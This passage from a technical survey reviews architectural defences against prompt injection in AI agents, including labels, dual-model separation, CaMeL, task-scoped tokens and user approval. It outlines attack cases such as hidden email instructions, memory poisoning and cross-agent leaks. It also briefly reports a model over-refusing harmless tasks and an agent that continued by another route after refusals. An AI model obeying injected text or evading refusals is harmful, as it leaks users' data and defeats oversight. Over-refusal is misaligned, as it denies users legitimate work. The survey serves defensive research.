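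FlowSeal places code between the agent and its tools to track which protected records the agent has read and intercept every attempt to write or share. The code approves or blocks known recipients. For an unknown recipient, a separate model receives only the protected records and the proposed text, and returns "safe" or "blocked". Because this model doesn't receive the conversation, an outsider has less opportunity to influence its output.

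Leaks in the shared-work attack fell to 0.5%. In another attack, the outsider learned facts from the agent's choices instead of its words, which is the kind of leak that explicit secrecy permits. FlowSeal reduced that leak from 75.6% to 2.3%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best other defence and 44.7% for the consent rules.

Tests with parts of FlowSeal switched off show that it depends heavily on the second model. When the researchers replaced that model's answer with a permanent "blocked", the agent completed no harmless tasks. With a permanent "safe", leaks rose to 24.9%. The labels ensure that the text is checked every time, but a model still decides whether it is safe, and the paper's proof of confidentiality assumes that the model decides correctly. FlowSeal was also too cautious when the data's owner was willing to consent to sharing. It completed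 the disclosure in 32.7% of those cases, compared with 61.0–85.6% for the prompt-based defences.

Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection to other defences. They write that FIDES relies on the language model to enforce its policies, but the FIDES paper describes a separate policy engine that checks every tool call. FIDES could still fail against their attacks because its designers assume that the user's messages are trustworthy, whereas the person talking to a FlowSeal agent may be the attacker.

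### Who assigns the labels

The information needed for confidentiality labels often exists already. FlowSeal takes it from access lists, email senders and contact databases, and the FIDES tests treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. Errors in these sources carry over to the labels. If somebody shared a pay review with the whole company by mistake, its label would make every employee a permitted reader.

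Integrity is harder to establish. A mail server can often authenticate a sender's address, and some timestamps come from the system itself, so different parts of one email deserve different labels. Costa and colleagues used a simpler rule in their tests, marking a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This is reasonable for comparing planners, but no company has a list of the places where future attacks will appear. The absence of successful attacks therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a company would get the labels right.

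Either policy can block a leak that the other misses because of a wrong label. If someone marks the salary file as public, a message to Eve passes the confidentiality check, but the integrity check still blocks it because her email influenced the message. In SearchLeak, Copilot treated the attacker's words as the user's own question, so labels would have wrongly marked them as trusted. But the stolen mail would still have been labeled confidential, so a confidentiality check that covered image addresses would have blocked its transfer to an outside server. The leak goes through when both labels are wrong, or when only one policy is in force and its label is wrong.

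Labels can also disappear when people copy text between programs. If Dana pastes a customer's complaint into an internal report, the file system records Dana as the author, and any instructions in the complaint become trusted. Marking every document that contains outside text as untrusted would prevent this, but it would also make much of a company's archive useless for consequential tasks. Girrens and Wang include the labels and tool policies among the things SPA has to trust, and warn that a mistake in them can cause SPA to reject safe work or allow unsafe work. They suggest letting a specific check raise the trust of a specific value. For the invoice, this could mean comparing the account number with the company's own record of the supplier.

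A label protects data only if nobody can change it undetected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works related to recording what agents do and where their information comes from. Few of them reported records that reveal tampering or carry proof of their origin. Without such protection, anyone who can edit the label store can add Eve to the salary file's readers or record Hugo as the author of her email, and the change may go unnoticed.

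## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions

Labels let the model that chooses an agent's actions read Eve's email, then restrict what the agent does. Separation keeps the email, including Eve's instructions, away from that model. FIDES partly does this by hiding text in variables, an idea that dates to a 2023 blog post.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the assistant between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, because an attacker may take it over at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores the texts and passes only their names to the privileged model. If Dana asks for a summary of Eve's latest email, it works like this:

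1. The privileged model reads Dana's request and asks for the email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show Dana $VAR2, and the controller inserts the text on her screen.

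Suppose the email also contains an instruction to find the salary file and send it to Eve. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for opening files and the salary file is not in its context. The privileged model could open the file but never receives the instruction. The summary can draw only on Eve's email, so there is no scope violation.

The protection depends on never passing free text from the quarantined model to the privileged one. Willison allows one exception, which FIDES also uses, for a choice from a fixed list that software can check. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets text through would remove the protection.

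### CaMeL: a program written before the outside text arrives

Willison's pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values those actions use. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send Hugo the document he requested at their last meeting. The document's title and Hugo's address are in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract both. If Eve has put an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return her address instead of Hugo's. The assistant then follows Dana's plan but sends the document to Eve.

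The system that Debenedetti and colleagues built, CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), adds a check on the values. It works in five steps:

1. The privileged model receives Dana's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. Where the program needs something from a text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for it in a set format, such as an email address.
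4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of the system, describes. Derived values inherit these restrictions, like labels in FIDES.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

For Dana's request, the program might look like this in simplified form:

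```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Hugo want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Hugo's address?", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment=fetch_document(title))
```

If the quarantined model returns Eve's address, the policy can check it against the document's permitted readers and block the message or prompt Dana for approval. If the notes had changed the document's title instead, the policy would not detect it, and Hugo would receive the wrong document, provided he was allowed to read it.

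*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) expresses the same design in a formal language. In its example, an injected email could not change the subject or body of the outgoing message, because the program had already set them. The recipient's address came from the email, so it kept its untrusted label.

Splitting the work between two models can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on Dana's own computer. The company that provides the larger planning model would then see her request but none of her documents.

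### What fixing the plan costs

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". On that benchmark, CaMeL was much more secure than filtering the tools or marking outside text, and it completed only somewhat fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. They did not claim to have solved prompt injection, because people must write and maintain the policies, and users tire of approving exceptions.

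*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on newer models. One of its authors, Shumailov, had also worked on the original. The researchers divided AgentDojo's 97 tasks among teams in which one agent delegates work to several specialists, and ran 949 attacks on each combination of model and arrangement. They left out the security policies, so the protection came only from the fixed plans.

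| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Attacks successful, no CaMeL | Attacks successful, CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

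Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its completion rates cover only the 45 tasks without refusals. CaMeL reduced completion rates far less for the two strongest models than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fits the claim that better planners cope better with a fixed plan. The pattern was less consistent on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, where GPT-5.5 lost 5 percentage points, GPT-4.1 lost 17, and Fable 5 lost 21.

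GPT-5.5 lost 13 points with CaMeL and showed no measurable security gain, because it had resisted every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because adaptive attackers have beaten every frontier model in large public tests. CaMeL is meant to defend against those attackers, and a fixed set of attacks does not represent them.

The attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asked a team of agents to send Julie a summary of job applications. The database contained a hidden instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated this text as data, but the agent in charge pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as its user's words, so its program included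 an extra email to the attacker. The remedy was to send instructions and data through separate channels and make the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This stopped all the attacks, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66.0%.

CaMeL is also significantly slower than filters and warnings, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because the model has to write a whole program instead of a short tool request. The model also has to know the format of each tool's output before seeing an example, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added a description of that format to every tool.

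Web browsing is harder to plan this way because a click has no fixed meaning until the page has loaded, and some buttons appear only after earlier clicks. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that designs like CaMeL had so far handled only simple settings with a few well-defined actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the separation to agents that operate a computer's screen, but leaves out CaMeL's data policies. It restricts how the planner can use the quarantined model and adds redundant checks to that model's work.

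### When the plan depends on the email

Suppose Dana says, "Do whatever Eve's email asks, if it's reasonable." When she asked for a summary, her request determined every action, and the email could affect only the text on her screen. This time the email determines which actions to take, so a planner that isn't allowed to read it can't write the plan.

The planner could prepare for a few likely requests. Its program might use the quarantined model to classify Eve's request as a meeting, a brochure, a copy of an invoice or something else, with a separate branch for each. Eve can choose among these branches but can't add one. This is safe if Dana would accept any of the branches, but the assistant has to stop when Eve wants something the planner didn't foresee.

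The condition "if it's reasonable" doesn't help, because one of the models has to read the email to check whether the condition is met. Eve's text can influence the result if the quarantined model does this, and using the privileged model removes the separation.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against injection, divides tasks by how much they leave to outside text:

- **Fully specified:** the user gives the action and all its details, such as a new postal address.
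- **Open parameters:** the user gives the action, but the details are elsewhere, as in "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt".
- **Open actions:** the user leaves the action itself to outside text, such as a to-do list on a web page.

The defences it tested became less effective as tasks left more to be determined by the outside text. CaMeL's tags are most useful when a task leaves a parameter open, as with Hugo's address. They are less useful for Dana's request about Eve's email, which leaves the action open.

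How often people make such requests matters, and benchmarks differ on this. Most AgentDojo tasks can be planned in advance, but all 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026) require the agent to change its plan and contain helpful instructions from third parties. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks. Some filters reduced the completion rate almost to zero because they could not distinguish the helpful instructions from the malicious ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise traced most of CaMeL's failed tasks to plans that could not change after the agent had seen the data.

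#### Asking before text becomes an instruction

Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), which Kim and colleagues built in 2025, lets the plan change if the user agrees. A trusted agent works step by step instead of writing a complete program, and it receives references such as #DATA0 in place of untrusted text. An untrusted agent reads the text. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, this agent may use some tools, but its access token gives it access only to non-sensitive resources, such as public web search.

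If the trusted agent needs to follow instructions in the text, it has the untrusted agent extract them and marks the result as a prompt. PFI then shows Dana the extracted text and its source. If she confirms that she fully trusts the text, it enters the trusted agent's context. PFI also alerts her when untrusted data is about to enter a sensitive tool call or the final answer, so by default even the summary of Eve's email would trigger an alert.

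On a modified AgentDojo with four models from 2024, PFI increased the share of tasks that an agent completed without an attack succeeding from 27.8% to 55.7%. No attack succeeded with PFI, but this result assumes that users respond correctly to alerts, because Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI alerted the user. PFI raised 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks before every tool call, but users would still have to answer about three questions for every two tasks.

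PFI took 63% more time and used 91% more tokens than an ordinary agent. Of 108 tasks that the ordinary agent completed and PFI did not, 76% failed because the trusted agent mishandled the references or sent the wrong queries about the data. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

A single approval also transfers a lot of authority. Dana may approve Eve's instructions because they begin with a sensible request for a meeting, but the rest of the text then also reaches an agent that has all of Dana's privileges.

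*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which outside text may supply only a narrow value for one particular field, after ordinary code has checked it. The system may use an error log to identify the file that failed, for example, but not to choose the tool or mark a change as approved. In 400 test runs with coding agents, 231 tasks finished safely and no unauthorised action got through. Under this rule, Eve's email could supply the date of a meeting, but Dana would have to authorise arranging one. Her request to do whatever is reasonable doesn't specify which actions she has authorised, so the system would have to refuse or ask her.

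### Two rules for choosing what an agent may combine

A company that can't rebuild its assistant around two models can restrict what one model combines. The simplest such rule, from Willison (2025), is that an agent should never have all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out). *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* lists 17 products in which researchers had found this kind of leak, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vendors fixed most of the leaks promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. Willison's warning is mainly for people who connect tools from different suppliers themselves, because no single vendor can fix the combination.

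Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. An email assistant could give up A by reading only mail from trusted senders, B by working without real data, or C by sending mail only to trusted recipients or after approval.

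Property C covers more than Willison's third element, because an agent can do harm without sending data anywhere. But the rule permits A and C together. In an addition to *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that this pair isn't safe even without private data. A web page could make a research agent post abuse on a public forum. This would not be a scope violation, so the objection matters more for general security than for protecting the salary file.

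Some products would hardly notice these rules, and others would lose what their makers advertise.

| Product | What the rules would remove | Does the main function survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace search that shows answers only to the user | Images, files and code that contact outside servers | Yes |
| Coding agent that works on a company's own code | Text from unknown authors | Mostly |
| Travel assistant | Booking or paying without confirmation | In part |
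| Assistant that answers email from strangers by itself | Either the strangers' mail or unsupervised replies | No |
| Agent that answers public bug reports using private code | Either the private code or the public replies | No |
| Browser agent that is signed in to the user's accounts | Either the accounts or acting without approval | No |

Sometimes the task requires one of the properties. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent that has to read untrusted content because it reviews code from a stranger. The developer then has to keep secrets out of the agent's reach or cut off its network access.

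#### When to withdraw a tool

An agent can also change which capabilities it combines during a task. Meta suggests letting an agent read the web first, then permanently switching off its ability to communicate before it opens internal data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result. It compares an agent with an otherwise identical one whose model never obeys outside text. The agent counts as secure if anything an attacker learns through an injection could also be learned by sending some email to the version that never obeys.

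His theorem covers agents with a fixed plan. Such an agent is secure by this definition if, when it first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection causes only one tool call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection. An agent that withdraws its sending tool after reading the email, but before opening a secret file, can still leak whatever it already had in memory.

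Memory also weakens a rule that counts properties per session. In an attack called SpAIware, a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory, so every later session began with the attacker's text already loaded. Dongol shows that, in his model of this case, withdrawing tools works only if the system treats the loaded memory as untrusted content too.

### False summaries and mixed texts

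None of these designs ensures that a summary is accurate, so Eve's hidden text can still keep a price increase out of the summary Dana reads. Meta states that its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers. Kim and colleagues measured a related problem by planting false information and phishing links instead of commands. With an unprotected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, these attacks affected 38% of tasks, compared with 12% for injected commands. PFI defends against them by alerting the user, who may not know that the information is false.

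A false answer can also trick the user into leaking data. Willison describes an attack in which the model outputs everything in its prompt, encoded as a meaningless-looking string, with instructions to paste it into a website to see a funny picture. If the quarantined model had only Eve's email, the string would contain nothing new to her, but if it also had private data, the string could expose that too.

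Ordinary tasks can easily cause this. Suppose Dana asks for a reply to Eve's email based on her private notes. The planner gives the quarantined model both the notes and the email, then sends the result to Eve. In Dongol's version of this case, the hostile email makes the model quote the notes in its reply. The quarantined model calls no tool and the plan runs as written, but the private notes still reach the attacker because the quarantined model, instead of the planner, has both texts in its context.

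CaMeL's tags prevent this leak by marking any reply that draws on private notes as private, so the policy blocks it. But the policy also blocks a legitimate reply that draws on the same notes. PFI prevents the leak by giving the untrusted agent as little trusted data as possible, but that agent then can't write a reply that needs the notes. An assistant could sometimes avoid the problem by having one model extract Eve's question and another look up the answer, as long as the question fits a form that the planner prepared in advance.

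Which branch a plan takes can also reveal a secret, as in FIDES. In another of Dongol's examples, a hostile email makes the quarantined model's answer depend on the notes, and the program sends Eve a 1 or a 0 based on that answer. Both numbers are public, so the tags allow either message. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this gap by also tagging values according to the conditions that led to them.

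The interpreter has to track all of those conditions, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's can miss some. Suppose a program sets "approved" to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the email contains a warning. Without a warning, "approved" stays "yes" and can keep its trusted label, although Eve's text decided its value.

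## Giving the assistant only the authority the task needs

Labels and separate models limit what Eve's text can influence. Another defence, task-scoped authority, limits what the assistant can do even if her text takes over the model. It gives the assistant permission only for the resources and actions that the current task needs.

### Whose authority the assistant can use

A mail server checks an assistant's credential, usually an access token, and permits any request the token covers, whatever its purpose. The token can be issued for the assistant's own account, for Dana, or for one task. That choice determines how much a hijacked assistant could reach while answering Dana's question about leave.

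| Authority | What a hijacked assistant could reach |
|---|---|
| The assistant's own service account | Everything the account can open, possibly including board minutes that Dana may not read |
| Dana's full rights | Her mail and chats, the salary file, and every other file she may open |
| A grant for this task | Published HR policies, with no right to send anything |

A service account is dangerous when it has broad access, as in the Supabase and GitLost attacks. A company could create an account that can open only HR policies, which would be safer than using Dana's full rights.

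Applications usually obtain a user's rights through OAuth, a standard that lets them act on an account without learning the password. Each permission, such as reading files or making transfers, is called a scope. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, points out that OAuth records consent only once, when the user grants access, which may be hundreds of calls before a given action. The permission is also broad. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants an agent to send Bob $100. The bank can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers, and approval covers any amount to any recipient.

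### From a request to a grant

A grant for Dana's question could work like this:

1. A policy program receives her question and a list of the available tools and document collections. No email or document has entered the context yet.
2. The program lists what the task needs, which is permission to search and read published HR policies.
3. An authorization service issues a token that carries this list and expires within minutes.
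4. Software outside the model checks every call against the list, including the resource and the other arguments.
5. If a call falls outside the list, the software refuses it. Dana can extend the grant, but retrieved text cannot.

The grant names a collection because nobody knows which file contains the answer before the search runs. It also keeps Eve's email out of the context, since this task doesn't need it.

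Sharma and colleagues built a stricter version called PAuth, in which each service works out for itself which calls to expect. Suppose a user asks her agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account if the Citi balance is over $1,000. Both banks receive her signed request. A language model at Chase translates it into a short program, and ordinary code extracts the one transfer Chase should expect and its condition. This model has no access to outside data, so instructions injected into an email cannot reach it.

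When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 with a signature and a record of the request that produced it. Chase uses the signed value to calculate a payment of $300. If the agent tries to send $301, or $300 to somebody else, Chase asks the user about that exact payment. A company rule could cap payments at $500, but Sharma and colleagues note that a user who asks for a $100 payment has not authorised one of $499.

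This precision reduces privacy somewhat, because every service involved receives the text of the whole task. Each service also has to run a model once per task, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 in the tests.

### The same model decisions under broad and narrow credentials

Task-scoped authority leaves the model as easy to hijack as before. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, an October study, therefore measures separately whether a model makes a harmful request and whether a service carries it out. Let I be the set of requests that the task authorises. If a model makes a request q,

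compromise: q ∉ I

harmful execution: q ∉ I, and the service executes q

Hagverdiyev recorded the request that each model made after reading hostile text, then submitted the same request to four versions of the service. Testing each credential in a separate run would have confused the credential's effect with changes in the model's behavior, because a model might request a deletion in one run and a harmless read in the next. One version accepted a broad token. The other three allowed only the actions and resources needed for the task. Of those three, one also required proof that the sender held a secret key, and another left the decision to a separate policy program.

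The test had 128 hand-written scenarios about files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small open models went through each scenario ten times. After a refusal, the model could make one more decision. The last column shows how often, under the basic narrow token, it then either made a permitted request that succeeded or stopped calling tools.

| Model | Requests outside the task | Executed with a broad token (share of all valid decisions) | Executed with a narrow token | Safe next step after refusal |
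|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 | 595 (93.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 | 484 (92.7%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 | 491 (78.1%) |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 | 83 (53.9%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 | 113 (100%) |

The service with the broad token executed 1,649 of the 2,054 requests outside the task. The other 405 failed for unrelated reasons, so their failure can't be attributed to narrow tokens. All three narrow versions refused every request outside the task and never refused a permitted one, so the secret key and the policy program made no measurable difference here. With the basic narrow token, models failed to recover safely after 288 refusals (14%), but no harmful action succeeded on the second try.

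Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correct check of this kind should produce zero. He also wrote the grants by hand, so the study shows how well a correct grant contains an attack. It did not check whether the final answers were correct. In a small extension with six AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with a broad token and none of 24 with a narrow one. The agent completed only five of the broad-token runs and six of the narrow-token runs, and only nine of 24 without an attack, so there is little evidence about usefulness.

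### What agent frameworks check

Developers usually build agents with a framework, software that runs the loop between model and tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026), Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are allowed.

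His demonstration used a pretend shop whose agent could change the bank account that receives the shop's income. A hijacked model generated a call to switch to the attacker's account, and LangChain's default code ran it because it named a real tool and had the correct format. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer limit the kinds of action and the key's permissions, but within those limits it forwards the amount and customer that the model supplies. The audit did not cover any checks that Stripe's remote servers may make. Developers can also add their own checks to any of the three.

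Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on a list that the shop had approved. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and could try again. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", because a simple comparison with the spending limit did not catch it. ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls in the test, but with so few, its true rate of needless refusals could be almost 30%.

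Mellafe Zuvic also compared crude injections with ones that presented the same action as part of the user's task. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of cases with the crude wording and 45.9% with the plausible one. This supports Cato's observation about Copilot, though one model tested in Spanish was less likely to obey the plausible version. A check on values gives the same result for either wording, because the call contains the same account number.

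### Passing authority to another agent

An agent often hands part of its work to others. If Dana's assistant gives its token to a sub-agent that reads mail, a hijacked sub-agent has all the assistant's rights. Each transfer should instead pass on a subset. If G₀ stands for Dana's rights, G₁ for the assistant's grant and G₂ for the sub-agent's,

G₂ ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀

A sub-agent might receive permission to read only one email. In the attack on a team of CaMeL agents, limiting the permission to sending the summary only to Julie would have stopped the extra copy.

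*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a broker that limits agents to the authority their tasks need. To delegate, an agent requests a new token from the broker. The new token has fewer rights and a short lifetime, and it works only for the program that receives it. Cancelling a token also cancels any tokens derived from it. The broker checks every tool call without using a model.

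They simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent could take all 8,100 with the original token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker's. That average simply reflects the size of the delegated tasks. More usefully, it stays the same when the company adds tools and files, while the number of actions a shared token allows grows. The simulation used no live model and did not have to translate real tool calls into its simple list of actions. The broker accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, but a thief could use a stolen token by also impersonating the program it belonged to. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

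Dividing responsibilities loses its value when agents can route approvals through one another, according to an industry analysis cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026).

### When the task needs both the file and outgoing mail

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to check the salary file, email Hugo about any errors, and answer Eve's question about a delivery date. A correct grant contains

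(read, salary file), (read, Eve's email), (send, mail)

If Eve's email makes the assistant send her the salaries, every call the assistant makes is one it has permission to make. Hagverdiyev concedes that checking calls against a list of allowed actions and resources cannot detect every leak through the arguments of a permitted call.

The company could add a rule about recipients. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) suggests checking that an email address belongs to a trusted domain. That would keep the salaries from reaching Eve but would also block the legitimate reply. A list that names Hugo and Eve as recipients allows both the reply and the leak. The rule has to specify which data each recipient may receive, so that salary data may go to Hugo but Eve may receive only the delivery date. Reader labels make this possible when they stay attached to the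 data as it enters the message.

The system can also split Dana's request into two tasks. One has the salary file and may write only to Hugo, and the other has Eve's email and the delivery records and may write only to Eve. With separate contexts and access tokens, neither task can leak the salaries to Eve. Splitting the request doesn't work when a single reply needs both private data and an outsider's text.

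*ActGov* (2026) combines a grant for the task with permanent rules, including one against outgoing network actions caused by injected text. That rule would stop Eve even if the grant allowed sending, but enforcing it requires knowing which text caused the action. To determine this, Surapani and colleagues propose keeping one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where content came from, and checking both at every tool call.

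A grant of this form also doesn't limit how often the agent may act. In one of Hagverdiyev's pilot tests, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice. An agent that may read a customer's record for a task could also steal ten thousand records through calls that are each permitted. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

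### Turning a request into a precise policy

The leave question is an easy case because Dana's words identify the subject, so the policy needs no outside text. Real requests often leave out what a policy needs. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) discusses a task in which an agent must invite a new colleague to Slack, using details from Bob's message to Alice. The narrowest grant would allow one invitation, to one person, for the channels that Bob listed. But the system does not know the name or the channels until it has read the message. A policy written after reading it depends on text that an attacker may have changed, while one written beforehand has to cover every possible colleague and channel.

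In a benchmark of 100 tasks, 71 were precise enough for PAuth to run without interrupting the user. The other 29 referred to files or left details out, so PAuth had to interrupt. After the researchers rewrote those 29 with all the details, all 100 ran without interruption. In both versions, PAuth flagged all 634 calls that did not belong to the task. The paper describes these calls as "blocked", but PAuth referred them to the user for approval, so a careless user could still allow one.

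An agent can avoid the interruption by filling in the missing details before it submits the task. If the request says to write to the third address in a contacts file, the agent looks up the address and highlights it in the text that the user signs. If Eve has changed that file, the user sees her address highlighted. Sharma and colleagues assume that users carefully review every task before submitting it.

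PAuth also treats anything a model writes as unpredictable. It works well for a fixed payment, but Dana would have to approve every reply to Eve that the model wrote in its own words.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should help write the policy. Mellafe Zuvic wouldn't let a model draft it even in advance, because an attack that corrupts a call could also corrupt the list used to check it. His rule suits a shop with one payout account, but a fixed list can't cover whatever Dana asks next. ActGov lets a model draft rules, which a formal checker and an administrator then review. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* argues that a model is essential somewhere in the security checks, since ordinary rules usually can't determine whether a change of plan serves the user's task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that policies must be specific to the task but warns that a policy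 written by a model isn't guaranteed to follow least privilege.

PAuth is the most defensible compromise for precise tasks. Its model reads only the user's words, and ordinary code makes every later decision. If the model mistranslates those words, the agent can still get the wrong permission, but an attacker cannot cause that error by planting an email.

### Asking the user

When the policy doesn't cover an action, the system asks Dana to approve it. A prompt that reads only "Send email?" doesn't give her enough information. Clicking "Allow" is meaningful consent, and so rules out a scope violation, only if she knows which data the assistant will use, who will receive it, and whose text prompted the request.

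*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of approving an assistant's actions with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

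| Who decides | Questions per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| A model, then the participant | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The reviewing model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who then approved nearly half of them. Participants with their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. Of the participants asked about reading private messages, 35.3% in the first group and 73.9% in the third agreed.

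Having to answer too many questions can't explain this pattern, since the group that answered the most approved the least. The comparison with the third group is imperfect, because people who had chosen "never" were not asked the question, and Yan later recruited extra participants for that group alone. The actions were also plausible extras, and the simulation took about 11 minutes, with no attacker and no real data at risk. Dana might be more careful with her own salary file, but she would also have to answer such questions for months.

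Evidence from real use suggests that habit and poor information weaken user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of questions per session. In 31, the question was uninformative. A request to run setup.py, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

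A useful approval system would therefore ask rarely and name the specific action. PAuth's question about sending $301 to a named account is a good model because the user can compare it with what she requested. For Dana, the equivalent question is "Send Hugo's salary figures to Eve, an outsider, because of Eve's email?"

### What standards required by late 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has the most detailed authorization rules for agents. Its *Authorization* (2026), revised on 28 July, makes authorization optional. Servers that support it over the web should follow the OAuth-based rules, while programs that communicate locally through standard input and output take credentials from their environment. The table adds requirements from MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

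| Control, where a server uses MCP authorization | Status |
|---|---|
| Accept only tokens issued for this server | Required |
| Pass the client's token on to another service | Prohibited |
| Request only the scopes an operation needs | Recommended |
| Issue short-lived tokens | Recommended |

A token for the mail server therefore won't open the file server. But within one server, a scope such as "files:read" doesn't specify the file or the task. If the server rejects a call for lack of permission, an agent acting for a user should request the missing scopes along with its old ones. So if Eve's email makes the model ask for the salary file and the server refuses, the refusal leads to a request for wider access, and Dana's approval may be the only remaining barrier. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires servers that relay access to other companies' services to name the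 requesting client and show the scopes on the consent page, but Dana can't tell from the scopes that an email caused the request.

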